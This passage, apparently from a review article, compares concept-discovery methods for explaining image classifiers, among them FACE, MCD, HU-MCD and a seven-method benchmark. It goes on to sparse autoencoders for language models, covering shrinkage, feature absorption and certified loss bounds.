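To measure consistency, Tran and colleagues ran the method ten times with and without the regularisers and kept the four runs with the largest effect on the classifier. They compared how the switches changed the classifier's predictions from one class to another. The runs agreed more with the regularisers than without them.

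This evidence is modest because four runs give only six pairs to compare, and selecting the best four hides how often the method failed altogether. Agreement also doesn't show that the concepts are right, since a method could return the same wrong concepts every time. The result still counts against the idea that regularisers only do harm, because if unregularised runs disagree, they cannot all have found the network's one definite set of concepts.

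Tran and colleagues also point out that inconsistency between runs lets users cherry-pick by retraining until they get concepts they like. So even if a designer leaves human preference out of the objective, it may still influence which run people report.

### Assumptions about the network instead of the reader

Vielhaben and colleagues could accept most of this. They object only to regularisers that enforce interpretability, and MCD's own assumptions, such as flat concepts and separate groups, are not about what people recognise. A search for flat groups can return a pattern that nobody has a name for, and rewarding familiar-looking patterns makes such a pattern less likely to be found.

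Assumptions about the network are also easier to check, in principle. An analyst can measure how well activations separate into groups, or repeat the search on a new sample of photographs and see whether it finds the same subspaces. Checking whether a concept looks familiar gives little evidence of whether the network uses it.

The two kinds of assumption can overlap. DMA's condition that concepts affect separate pixels describes how images come about, but it also favours the compact, nameable parts that people like. Tran and colleagues prefer small changes because they are easier to read, but this preference may also be a good assumption about the classifier for handwritten letters, where a single stroke can decide the class.

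The third premise holds only conditionally. A method without interpretability regularisers can recover the network's concepts if its other assumptions are true of the network. Leaving the regularisers out removes one possible source of error, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

### A regulariser for faithfulness

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, in *FACE*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, chose an assumption that concerns the model directly. They cite the theorem of Locatello and colleagues and argue that a method can narrow down the possible concepts by requiring them to preserve the model's predictions. Their method, FACE, starts from the same non-negative factorisation as ICE and CRAFT and minimises

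½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + λ × KL(*p* ‖ *q*), with no negative numbers in *U* or *W*.

*A* is a table of activations, *U* holds the amount of each concept, and *W* holds the concept directions. The first term measures how badly the concepts rebuild the activations. In the second, *p* is the list of class probabilities that the model computes from the real activations, and *q* is the list it computes from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

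KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*),

is 0 when the two lists agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty has the usual form of a regulariser, but it rewards agreement with the model instead of readability.

Bhusal and colleagues justify it with a known result called Pinsker's inequality:

Σ*ᵢ* |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*| ≤ √(2 × KL).

For the probabilities used earlier, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the divergence is 0.097. The limit is therefore 0.44, and the actual difference is 0.4. Reconstruction error alone gives no such limit, because a small error in the activations can change the probabilities greatly if it lies in a direction with large class weights.

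They tested FACE with 25 concepts per class on photographs that the networks had classified correctly. When they replaced the activations of photographs of trains with CRAFT's reconstructions, ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but with FACE's it stayed at 100%. The table gives ResNet-34's results on three image collections. Each cell lists the divergence (lower is better), then a deletion score (higher means that accuracy fell faster as the top concepts were removed).

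| Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.359; 0.484 | 0.240; 0.752 | 0.220; 0.891 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.596; 0.632 | 0.600; 0.691 | 0.458; 0.894 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.212; 0.365 | 0.110; 0.604 | 0.021; 0.635 |

FACE ranked first throughout, and also on insertion and with a second network. It reconstructed the activations less accurately than ICE, as expected, because it also has to match the model's predictions.

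It is less clear that the penalty produced these gains. Bhusal and colleagues report that even a tiny weight, such as λ = 10⁻⁵, improves faithfulness on ImageNet. A working penalty should lower the divergence, but in their ImageNet sweep it was 0.302 at every weight listed from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at 10⁵. At 10⁻⁵ the penalty adds only about 0.000003 to the total, and the search stops once the total changes by less than 0.001 per step. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that large weights fail because matching probabilities across 1,000 classes is hard. That could explain the rise, but not how such a small weight could help. The evidence that the penalty helps is stronger for CelebA, where they had only four classes and found that weights up to about 10⁵ improved the faithfulness scores.

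Some of FACE's advantage may come from its starting values, which it takes from a standard decomposition of the activations. For the class "golf", these gave a divergence of 0.09 and a deletion score of 0.92, while random starting values gave 1.49 and 0.39.

Even a penalty that works perfectly would leave the rotation problem partly unsolved. Both terms of FACE's objective depend only on the product *UW*ᵀ. Mixing the concept directions and undoing the mixture in the amounts leaves this product unchanged, along with the reconstruction error, the divergence and Pinsker's limit. The ban on negative numbers rules out some of these mixtures, but nothing else does. The penalty can help determine which part of the activations the concepts cover, but not how that part is divided among them.

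This matters for the examples that Bhusal and colleagues give. For photographs of people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was the hair and ICE's was the forehead, while FACE's covered facial features. They conclude that the model relies on facial features. That may be true, but FACE's better scores are stronger evidence for its 25 concepts as a set than for any one of them. Bhusal and colleagues also did not test whether the penalty makes concepts easier or harder for people to understand, and leave that to future user studies.

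## How people read discovered concepts, and whether readable methods are less faithful

A set of concepts can be readable in one sense but not in another. For example, someone shown five discovered concepts for "police van" might recognise a van in all of them without knowing how they differ. A concept may match an idea the person already has a word for, different people may give it the same name, and they may be able to tell it apart from other concepts of the same class. The whole set may also be small enough to keep in mind. The coherence and distinctness that Yeh and colleagues reward are stand-ins for these properties, which only people can confirm.

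### Matching words a person already has

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) treat interpretability as communication with a particular person. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Marconato et al. call a machine's concepts aligned with a person's if the person can apply their own concept names to the machine's concepts without changing what the names mean.

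They picture the person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person knows. Turning the "blue lights" knob changes the blue lights in the scene and nothing else, and the person watches which of the machine's numbers respond. Each machine concept *z_j* has to take the form

*z_j* = μ*_j*(*h_i*, *n_j*),

where *h_i* is the amount of one of the person's concepts and *n_j* is random noise. Only one *h* appears in the formula, so turning any other knob must leave *z_j* alone. The average of μ*_j* over the noise must also either always rise or always fall as *h_i* increases. Suppose a machine concept depends only on the number of windows in a van and takes the values 5, 1 and 7 for vans with none, one and two. It responds to a single knob, but a person who saw the number fall and then rise would struggle to call it "windows".

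A looser version of the definition lets a group of machine concepts correspond jointly to a group of human ones. For example, a network might record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of horizontal and vertical position. Marconato and colleagues accept such mixing within a group as long as the person can anticipate how changing the machine concepts affects the human ones, and vice versa. They would not expect this to work for a group that combined nose shape with sky colour. The looser version suits methods like MCD, whose concepts have dozens of dimensions, because it lets those dimensions mix freely, provided that they are grouped together both by the person and in the network's activations.

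A reader can misunderstand even perfectly aligned concepts through inattention or because there are too many of them. Perfect alignment is also not strictly required, because small differences in meaning rarely stop people from understanding each other, and only the concepts that appear in an explanation need to match. For example, a person checking a classifier of ripe apples needs to share its concept of red but not its concept of blue.

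Discovery methods that use no labels don't take the reader's vocabulary into account. Marconato and colleagues add that the link between interpretability and commonly preferred properties, such as orthogonality, is unclear. An interpretability regulariser can therefore produce concepts that have the property it encourages but that a given reader still cannot name.

### Familiar but unfaithful, faithful but unfamiliar

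Alignment relates the extracted concepts to the person, and faithfulness relates them to the model. Marconato and colleagues call the two properties "orthogonal" because either can hold without the other.

Suppose a network has an activation that tracks blue lights exactly but has zero weight in the "police van" logit. A concept built on that activation is perfectly aligned, but an explanation that lists it as a reason for the prediction is wrong. The earlier pair of directions that mixed lights and lettering, "equal parts of both" and "first minus second", has the opposite problem. The pair can reproduce the logit exactly, but changing either the lights or the lettering changes both concepts, so neither concept can be named "lights" or "lettering".

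Explanations that are both readable and faithful can require many labelled examples if the network itself mixes the person's concepts. Marconato and colleagues consider a person with ℓ yes-or-no concepts and a network that holds the same information in scrambled form. Learning a reversible map between the two may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, which is 1,024 for ten concepts. If the network's representation is already aligned with the person's concepts, the number grows only in proportion to ℓ.

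A familiar concept name guarantees little about what a network has learned, because the name can depend on the labelled data used to explain the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice with the same method, changing only the collection of labelled photographs that supplied the concepts. The explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but consisted of "plaything" and "road" with the other. They also labelled 123 neurons by the concept each responded to most, and 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector using the first collection and a horse detector using the second.

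They repeated the comparison with concept activation vectors, the directions that TCAV learns from examples. For 32 concepts, the vectors from both collections did reasonably well at separating photographs with the concept from those without it. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine below 0.1, so they were typically close to perpendicular. The network might use several directions for "rock", but if it uses only one, the two "rock" vectors cannot both be that direction.

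Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many labelled concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but a linear classifier on a network's features recognised each of these less reliably than it recognised bathrooms. The network therefore probably does not identify bathtubs first and infer the bathroom from them, although a weak or partial bathtub signal could still contribute.

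### How many concepts people can use

In the same paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to work with explanations made of named concepts. One such explanation scores "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 visual concepts, and the reader has to check which of them appear in the photograph. Participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts per image when given 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when given 32. Most participants wanted explanations with at most 32 concepts, while existing methods use hundreds or even thousands.

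Results varied by about 25 percentage points on either side of these averages, so 32 is not a sharp limit. The participants also had a name for every concept, whereas readers of discovered concepts must first work out from example images what each one shows. They will probably manage fewer.

Even so, the PCA version of MCD produces 147 concepts per class, far more than these participants wanted, while MCD itself produces about five, well within their limit. MCD's multidimensional concepts therefore reduce the number of items a reader has to handle, though each item may still be hard to understand.

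People may not be able to predict a model's output from a short list of concepts. Participants predicted it correctly 64.8% of the time with explanations of 8 concepts, and 60.0% of the time with explanations that showed example images instead. Given the wide variation in both groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage. Predicting the output is a more demanding test than recognising concepts, and closer to what an analyst wants from an explanation.

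### Readability as coherence

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, looked for an automatic substitute. They worked with small language models, mainly Pythia-70M. For each concept, they collected the words that activated it most strongly and the surrounding words that most affected that activation. They scored how similar these words were in meaning, using the cosine between their numerical representations. A second score measured the same similarity among the words the model became most likely to produce when the concept was highly active.

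Three people rated the same concepts from 1 to 5. The automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their ratings on the input side and 0.80 on the output side. A more expensive method, which asks GPT-4 to describe each concept and then guess where it is active, reached 0.67 on the input side but only 0.12 on the output side. Input-side and output-side interpretability were also largely unrelated. People can find the words that trigger a concept easy to summarise and still not understand what the concept makes the model write.

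A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few at a time. The concepts found by one such network were more readable on average than single neurons, but they ranged from obvious to baffling. One responded to "north", "west", "east" and "South", and another to "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician".

Readers also need to tell concepts apart, which the coherence score doesn't measure because it is calculated for one concept at a time. Two nearly identical compass-point concepts would both score well. Li and colleagues recommend the score mainly for sorting through large numbers of concepts and still want human evaluation for rigorous work.

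They also measured each concept's faithfulness by slightly strengthening it or removing it from the activations and recording how the model's output changed. The correlations between these measures and the readability scores were between 0.0 and 0.3, whereas they should have been negative if readable concepts were generally less important to the model. The evidence is limited to small models and depends on perturbation tests, which have known problems. The slightly positive values may also reflect the mix of concepts, since the autoencoder's concepts scored higher than neurons on both readability and faithfulness, and pooling the two groups would produce a positive correlation even if there were none within either. Still, the result does not support the idea that concepts become more readable by losing influence on the output.

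### Giving MCD segments that people would draw

Vielhaben and colleagues judged how readable MCD's concepts were by looking at examples themselves. Grobrügge and colleagues asked other people to judge this, and built HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), a version of MCD designed to be easier to read.

HU-MCD begins with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on human-drawn outlines to divide photographs into regions. For each class, Grobrügge and colleagues ran the model on 400 photographs and kept the finest available division, ignoring regions smaller than 1% of the image. This limits the candidate concepts, before the search begins, to tyres, windows and other regions that a person might have outlined.

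Networks take full rectangular images as input, so irregular regions are awkward to process. ACE enlarges each segment and fills the rest of the image with grey. HU-MCD instead passes the image and the region's outline through the network together and discards values that depend only on the hidden part. It starts discarding them after the first layer, so a narrow strip around the outline remains visible. Without that strip, the network could lose the shape of a tyre cut out along its edge. For regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks the outline slightly, because the strip around a large background region could otherwise reveal the shape of the object in front of it.

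From there the method follows MCD, so the constraint affects which subspaces it finds but not how it splits the logit among them.

Using human-style outlines did not limit HU-MCD to concepts people would expect. For "tailed frog", one of its concepts showed human hands, presumably because people often hold frogs when photographing them. Segmentation does not hide a surprising object that has its own outline, though it can hide a pattern that crosses outlines.

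### What 41 people could match

Grobrügge and colleagues recruited 41 people online to compare HU-MCD, ACE and MCD. Each question showed a test image with one region highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each represented by example images. Participants chose the concept they thought the region belonged to. They also marked the concepts they found recognisable and labelled each of those in one or two words. Every participant answered 15 questions, five for each method, with the methods in random order.

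| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and given a label no other candidate received | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of people's labels for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of labels for different concepts of a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

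People found half of MCD's concepts recognisable, slightly more than ACE's, but matched the fewest test images to them. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class looked very similar, so participants could recognise each one but not distinguish it from the rest. The labels support this explanation, because two labels for the same MCD concept were barely more alike (0.41) than labels for different concepts (0.38), which made it hard to tell from a label which concept it described. For HU-MCD, the difference was 0.21.

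MCD's design makes this result less surprising. No penalty pushes its concepts apart, and its coarse heatmaps produce blocky regions that can cover parts of several objects. If two subspaces respond to overlapping parts of a van, their example images may look almost the same even though the network treats them differently. The participants saw only those images, so the study cannot show whether the concepts themselves were alike. But clear outlines alone do not explain HU-MCD's lead, because ACE also shows segments and reached only 43%.

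The researchers who designed HU-MCD ran the study. They excluded participants who matched fewer than 20% of the images correctly, which they took to be the score expected from random choice among five candidates. This assumes one choice per question, but participants could choose up to three candidates or none, and someone who always chose three at random would include the right one 60% of the time. The exclusion also raises the averages. Every participant saw all three methods, so neither problem obviously favours HU-MCD, and its lead of 39 percentage points over MCD is too large for them to explain. However, MCD's 31% may be closer to guessing than it appears.

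The study covers ten classes of everyday objects and animals and tests whether people can sort examples, not whether they can predict the classifier. It is good evidence that human-trained segments make concepts easier to distinguish. It also supports Vielhaben and colleagues' warning that concepts found without interpretability regularisers may confuse non-experts.

Grobrügge and colleagues report that HU-MCD gains this readability without losing faithfulness. They deleted and inserted concepts in 500 images and found that the classifier's accuracy changed faster with HU-MCD's concepts than with ACE's. HU-MCD clearly beat MCD on deletion and did better or about as well on insertion. But each method removed concepts differently, with HU-MCD masking them inside the network, so the results depend on how concepts were removed as well as which concepts each method found. The evaluation also excludes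 segments that best matched the residual, on the assumption that they hold little of conceptual importance.

### Seven methods under one measure

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven discovery methods. SURF adds up the concepts' weighted scores and measures how far the sum is from the network's output. Each method found five concepts per class in their ResNet-50, which classifies everyday objects and animals. They adapted this count for Yeh and colleagues' method and the sparse autoencoder, which find concepts that all classes share. They gave the autoencoder 505 features for the 101 classes and let it use five at a time.

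| Method | Probability error | Average logit error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the seven methods was faithful. Even the best one misplaced about a fifth of the probability on average. In their sanity check, an explanation made of random concepts and random importances had a probability error of 0.883 and a logit error of 3.17. The first four methods in the table had larger logit errors than this random explanation, and only ICE clearly beat it on probabilities.

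Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor scores, both of which came up earlier for MCD. First, five of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. Second, MCD, HU-MCD and ICE need their residuals to add up to the logit, while the other four methods do not.

The ranking also depends on the importances each method supplies. ICE uses TCAV scores, which were never meant as multipliers. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances directly from the network's class weights, which are on the right scale by construction. ICE's 98.9% agreement on the top class despite a large logit error may therefore have more to do with its importances than with its concepts.

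Another advantage of MCD and HU-MCD is their use of subspaces, which capture more of the network with the same number of concepts. Kumar and Ahuja credit the methods' good scores to this. Each dimension of a subspace has its own score and importance in the calculation, so five concepts can supply far more than five numbers. A reader who sees only how strongly each of the five concepts is present could not repeat the calculation. This is hard to reconcile with Kumar and Ahuja's own view that a surrogate should reflect arithmetic the reader could do.

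The ranking of the methods also changes with the network. In VGG11, an older image classifier, ICE had a lower probability error (0.616) than MCD (0.738). In a network that recognises facial attributes, MCD had a lower logit error (2.83) than the sparse autoencoder (3.16). The benchmark includes HU-MCD results only for the ResNet-50, because the method requires architecture changes that Kumar and Ahuja could not make for the other networks.

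### What the number of concepts does to the trade-off

HU-MCD's results with five concepts per class do not fit Kumar and Ahuja's claim that simplifying an explanation for human readers inevitably makes it less faithful. HU-MCD, which uses readable segments, had a lower probability error than MCD (0.384 against 0.426). People had also found its concepts much easier to match, although that study used other classes and a differently trained ResNet50.

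As Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, MCD and HU-MCD both improved steadily and then levelled off, but MCD overtook HU-MCD and ended up more faithful. This qualifies Grobrügge and colleagues' claim, based on deletion and insertion tests, that HU-MCD is the more faithful method.

A constraint meant for human readers can improve faithfulness in MCD because the search groups activations and does not optimise agreement with the model's output. If it did optimise that agreement, a constraint could never improve the best value it could reach. Restricting the candidates to well-outlined regions can make the groups better or worse at predicting the output, so the effect has to be measured.

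An invented example shows that which of two methods accounts for more of a network's output can depend on how many patterns are counted. The network's logit for one photograph is 10. One method accepts only patterns with clear outlines and finds two, which contribute 5 and 3. The other accepts any pattern and finds four, which contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Concepts allowed | Clear outlines only | Any pattern |
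|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |

With one or two concepts, the restricted method is easier to read and closer to the logit. With four, requiring clear outlines loses 2 of the 10. HU-MCD and MCD may behave this way if a few large, clearly outlined parts account for much of each logit and patterns that cross outlines account for the rest. Kumar and Ahuja did not test this explanation.

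How much faithfulness is lost for readability therefore depends on the method and on how many concepts the explanation may contain. Adding concepts to CDISCO, CRAFT, ICE or the method of Yeh and colleagues brought little improvement or made one of the errors worse, so longer explanations from these methods give the reader more to read for almost no benefit. With more concepts, the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated.

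Across the seven methods, omitting a preference for readability did not reliably produce faithful concepts. CDISCO, which does not reward readable directions, had the highest probability error. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest, although it limits how many features can be active, which people often defend as making concepts easier to read. These methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of any one restriction. HU-MCD and MCD are more alike, but they differ in both how they choose regions and how they process them.

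More concepts also make an explanation harder to read, and Kumar and Ahuja cite psychological research on how few items people can hold in working memory. They suggest choosing the number of concepts at which faithfulness levels off. That is sensible if readers can handle that many. If they cannot, the analyst has to use fewer and compare methods at that number. For five concepts, the evidence from this one network favours HU-MCD. For longer explanations, the analyst has to weigh MCD's advantage in faithfulness against a readability problem that may grow with the number of concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues' participants already struggled to tell MCD's candidates apart when choosing among only five at a time.

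## Sparsity as an interpretability regulariser in language models

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which had the lowest error in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, is mainly used to study language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. At every layer, it has a list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, and the layer adds its output to that list. An SAE rebuilds such a list from a dictionary of directions called features.

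### Two reasons for wanting few active features

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard form. The SAE computes an amount for each of its *m* features from the activations *x*, then adds up the feature directions in those amounts to get a reconstruction *x̂*:

*h* = ReLU(*W*_E *x* + *b*_E),  *x̂* = *W*_D *h* + *b*_D.

Training minimises

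‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*h*₁| + … + |*h_m*|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the amounts. Each direction (a column of *W*_D) is fixed at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling every direction and halving every amount. The dictionary has many more features than the list it rebuilds has numbers. In a public SAE for Gemma-2-9B, 16,384 features rebuild lists of 3,584 numbers, and typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any token.

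One reason for the sparsity penalty is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents more features than it has activation dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works if few features are present at once. The other reason is to keep explanations short enough for people to use. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that even if every feature in a dictionary matched exactly one concept, thousands could still be active on a single input.

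Sparsity can serve as an assumption about how many features the network uses, or as an interpretability regulariser that limits the number of features a reader has to follow. These two purposes can require different penalty strengths, because the network may not use the same number of features as a reader can follow.

### What the penalty settles

Without a sparsity penalty, an SAE has the rotation problem described earlier, because many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, the first for French text and the second for legal text, and a French cookery page gives (3, 0). A dictionary with one feature for each entry reconstructs this from amounts of 3 and 0. A rotated dictionary could have the features "equal parts of both" and "first minus second", plus "second minus first" because ReLU does not allow negative amounts. It also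 reconstructs (3, 0) exactly, using 2.12 of each of the first two features. The penalty is λ times the sum of the amounts, which is 3λ for the first dictionary and 4.24λ for the rotated one, so training favours the first.

The result depends on the SAE's training data. If French appeared only in legal documents, with activations such as (3, 3), the sparsity penalty would be 6λ for two separate features but only 4.24λ for a single "equal parts" feature. Training would then merge French and law, even if later layers of the model used them separately. Sparsity therefore favours directions that capture what occurs together in the data, and these match the network's concepts only to the extent that the network divides the data the same way.

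### Shrunken amounts, and hard limits instead of penalties

The L1 penalty also shrinks the amounts. If a feature's true amount is 3 and its direction is already correct, training minimises (3 − *h*)² + λ*h*, where *h* is the SAE's estimate of the amount. The minimum is at *h* = 3 − λ/2, which is 2.5 when λ = 1. If the feature directions are at right angles, the same penalty lowers every amount by 0.5, stopping at zero, so a true amount of 1 becomes 0.5 and a true amount of 0.4 becomes 0. Weak features therefore lose a larger share of their amount than strong ones, and some are removed.

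*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this effect, called shrinkage, to a property of L1 penalties that Tibshirani described in 1996. It credits Wright and Sharkey with identifying shrinkage in SAEs in 2024. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that shrinkage systematically distorts the rebuilt activations and can harm the predictions a model makes from them.

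*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) held fixed the features that each SAE had selected for a batch of data, along with their directions, and recomputed only their activations to minimise reconstruction error. For an SAE trained with the L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. For an SAE trained without the penalty, reconstruction improved somewhat, but the average activation did not change. The penalty had therefore pushed activations downward, which ordinary training error would not explain.

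Several designs reduce the bias that a sparsity penalty adds to estimates of feature strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates detecting which features are present, where the penalty is useful, from estimating their strength, where it only adds bias. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a learned threshold, set activations below it to zero and leave the rest unchanged. Their training penalises the number of active features (L0) instead of the sum of their activations.

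Top-k SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit. For each input, they keep the *k* largest amounts and set the rest to zero (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026, *Beyond the Hard Budget*). With true amounts of 3, 1 and 0.4 and *k* = 2, the SAE can output 3, 1 and 0, where the L1 penalty gave 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Sparsity becomes a built-in constraint, like the right angles in PCA, and *k* replaces λ in controlling it. The same limit applies to every token, however much information it carries, whereas a JumpReLU SAE can use more features for some tokens than for others.

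These designs remove shrinkage, or most of it, but they still reward describing each input with few features, and that causes other distortions.

### When a general feature skips its own examples

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the word is "snake". Its activations are then (1, 1) for "snake" and (1, 0) for other words that start with S. A dictionary that contains both directions represents "snake" with two active features, each with a value of 1. Another dictionary replaces the second direction with a blend of the two, (0.71, 0.71). It represents "snake" with one active feature, the blend, with a value of 1.41, and reconstructs all the activations equally well.

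The second dictionary does better under every form of sparsity. It lowers the L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, and it uses one fewer active feature, which reduces an L0 penalty and frees a place under Top-k. However, its "starts with S" feature is inactive for one word that starts with S. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, explains that training encourages absorption whenever one concept implies another. A "starts with S" feature might be active on 95% of the tokens that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

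The model can still use the first letter of "snake", since the blend contains it. An analyst who switches off the "starts with S" feature will not remove that information for this word, and could not tell this from the feature's strongest examples.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) documented absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In a case study, the feature for a first letter was unexpectedly inactive while another feature carried the letter's effect on the output. The SAEs' first-letter features varied widely in how many of the right tokens they activated on and how many wrong ones they included. None did as well as a linear probe, a single direction trained on labelled examples. This is unsurprising because the probe was trained with labels, but it shows that the information is available along one direction that the SAEs did not isolate. Tuning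 the SAEs reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

To measure absorption, researchers find the few features that best predict each letter, then count the tokens on which these features miss the letter and other features compensate. A letter may legitimately be split across several features, such as one for capitals and one for lowercase, and researchers must avoid counting these splits as absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts an extra feature as a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, where F1 is a score that penalises both missed tokens and false alarms.

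### Features that multiply, and structure that is not sparse

Concepts can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, and a reader may welcome the extra detail. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Splitting can also hide how the model combines concepts. Suppose a model represents three languages and three topics separately. Six features are enough to describe any text, with two active at a time. If the dictionary has room for nine features, it can instead have one for each combination, such as "French law" or "German cookery", and only one needs to be active at a time. Sparsity favours the nine combined features, but they no longer show the reader that the model represents "French" separately from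 the topic.

Concepts that span several dimensions cause a similar problem. Suppose a model places the twelve months around a circle in a plane, 30 degrees apart. Four directions (two axes and their opposites) could rebuild every month, but a month 30 degrees from an axis would need coefficients of 0.87 and 0.5, for a penalty of 1.37λ. With one direction per month, the penalty for each month is only λ, so the sparse dictionary lists twelve features. A reader can immediately name each one but may not notice the circle, even if the model works out "three months later" by a quarter turn around it. MCD would allow the plane to count as one concept.

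*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds multi-dimensional units to SAEs and compares absorption in these SAEs with absorption in single-direction ones. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* addresses a simpler case, a single scale with two opposite ends, such as formal and informal. A standard SAE needs two features to represent this scale because ReLU prevents negative activations. The paper's design lets a single feature take both signs.

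Sparsity is even less suited to a quantity that is always present. Suppose every token's activations include its position in the text, as an amount between 0 and 0.8. The SAE's constant term *b*_D can supply the average of 0.4 without any penalty, which leaves differences of at most 0.4 either way. At λ = 1, the penalty removes any amount up to 0.5, so the SAE never activates a feature for position and the differences become part of the reconstruction error. A Top-k SAE could keep such a feature, but it would be one of the *k* active features on nearly every token.

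### How much the model's predictions suffer

Researchers can measure the total loss by putting the reconstruction back into the model and running the later layers on it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs at every layer, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and a target of 80 or 160 active features per token.

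Doubling the number of active features hardly changed the share of the activations' variance that the SAEs explained, but it generally brought the model's predictions closer to the originals. The extra features therefore carried information that the later layers used. This is evidence against the idea that the smallest components are noise that a sparse description can safely drop.

A larger dictionary did not always help. On the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, SAEs with 65,000 features recovered the model's predictions less consistently than those with 16,000. He et al. suggest that splitting and absorption had broken stable features into less consistent ones, but they did not test this.

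Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned the same substitution into a formal guarantee. Their measure is the loss in bits, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. They prove that

loss of the model ≤ loss with the SAE + average difference between the two losses + Δη.

Here η is the probability that a new text needs a feature that never appeared in a calibration sample, and Δ is the widest possible range of the loss. Further terms allow for sampling error and shrink as the test sample grows. The certificate counts as informative if the right-hand side is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

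Llama-3-8B had a loss of 5.29 bits, compared with 16.97 bits for uniform guessing. The last column below shows the value the certificate would converge to with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Loss with the SAE (bits) | Same most likely next token | Certificate with unlimited data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
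| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

The SAEs at layers 4 to 16 could not be certified with any amount of data. With the layer 4 reconstruction, the model did little better than uniform guessing. Reconstruction errors were larger in the early layers, and later layers amplified them. One test prompt stated that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist. The model had to supply the last word of the conclusion that Mira is not completely "silent". It predicted an exclamation mark with the layer 12 reconstruction and the correct word with the layer 24 reconstruction, where one of the most active features pointed to "silent", "silence" and "quiet".

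These results do not show that early layers are generally hard to describe sparsely. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small, and He and colleagues' SAEs recovered most of Qwen3's performance in its first two layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept only a fixed number of the largest feature activations in their tests. Some of the SAEs may have been trained with a different rule, and that mismatch could have caused some of the damage.

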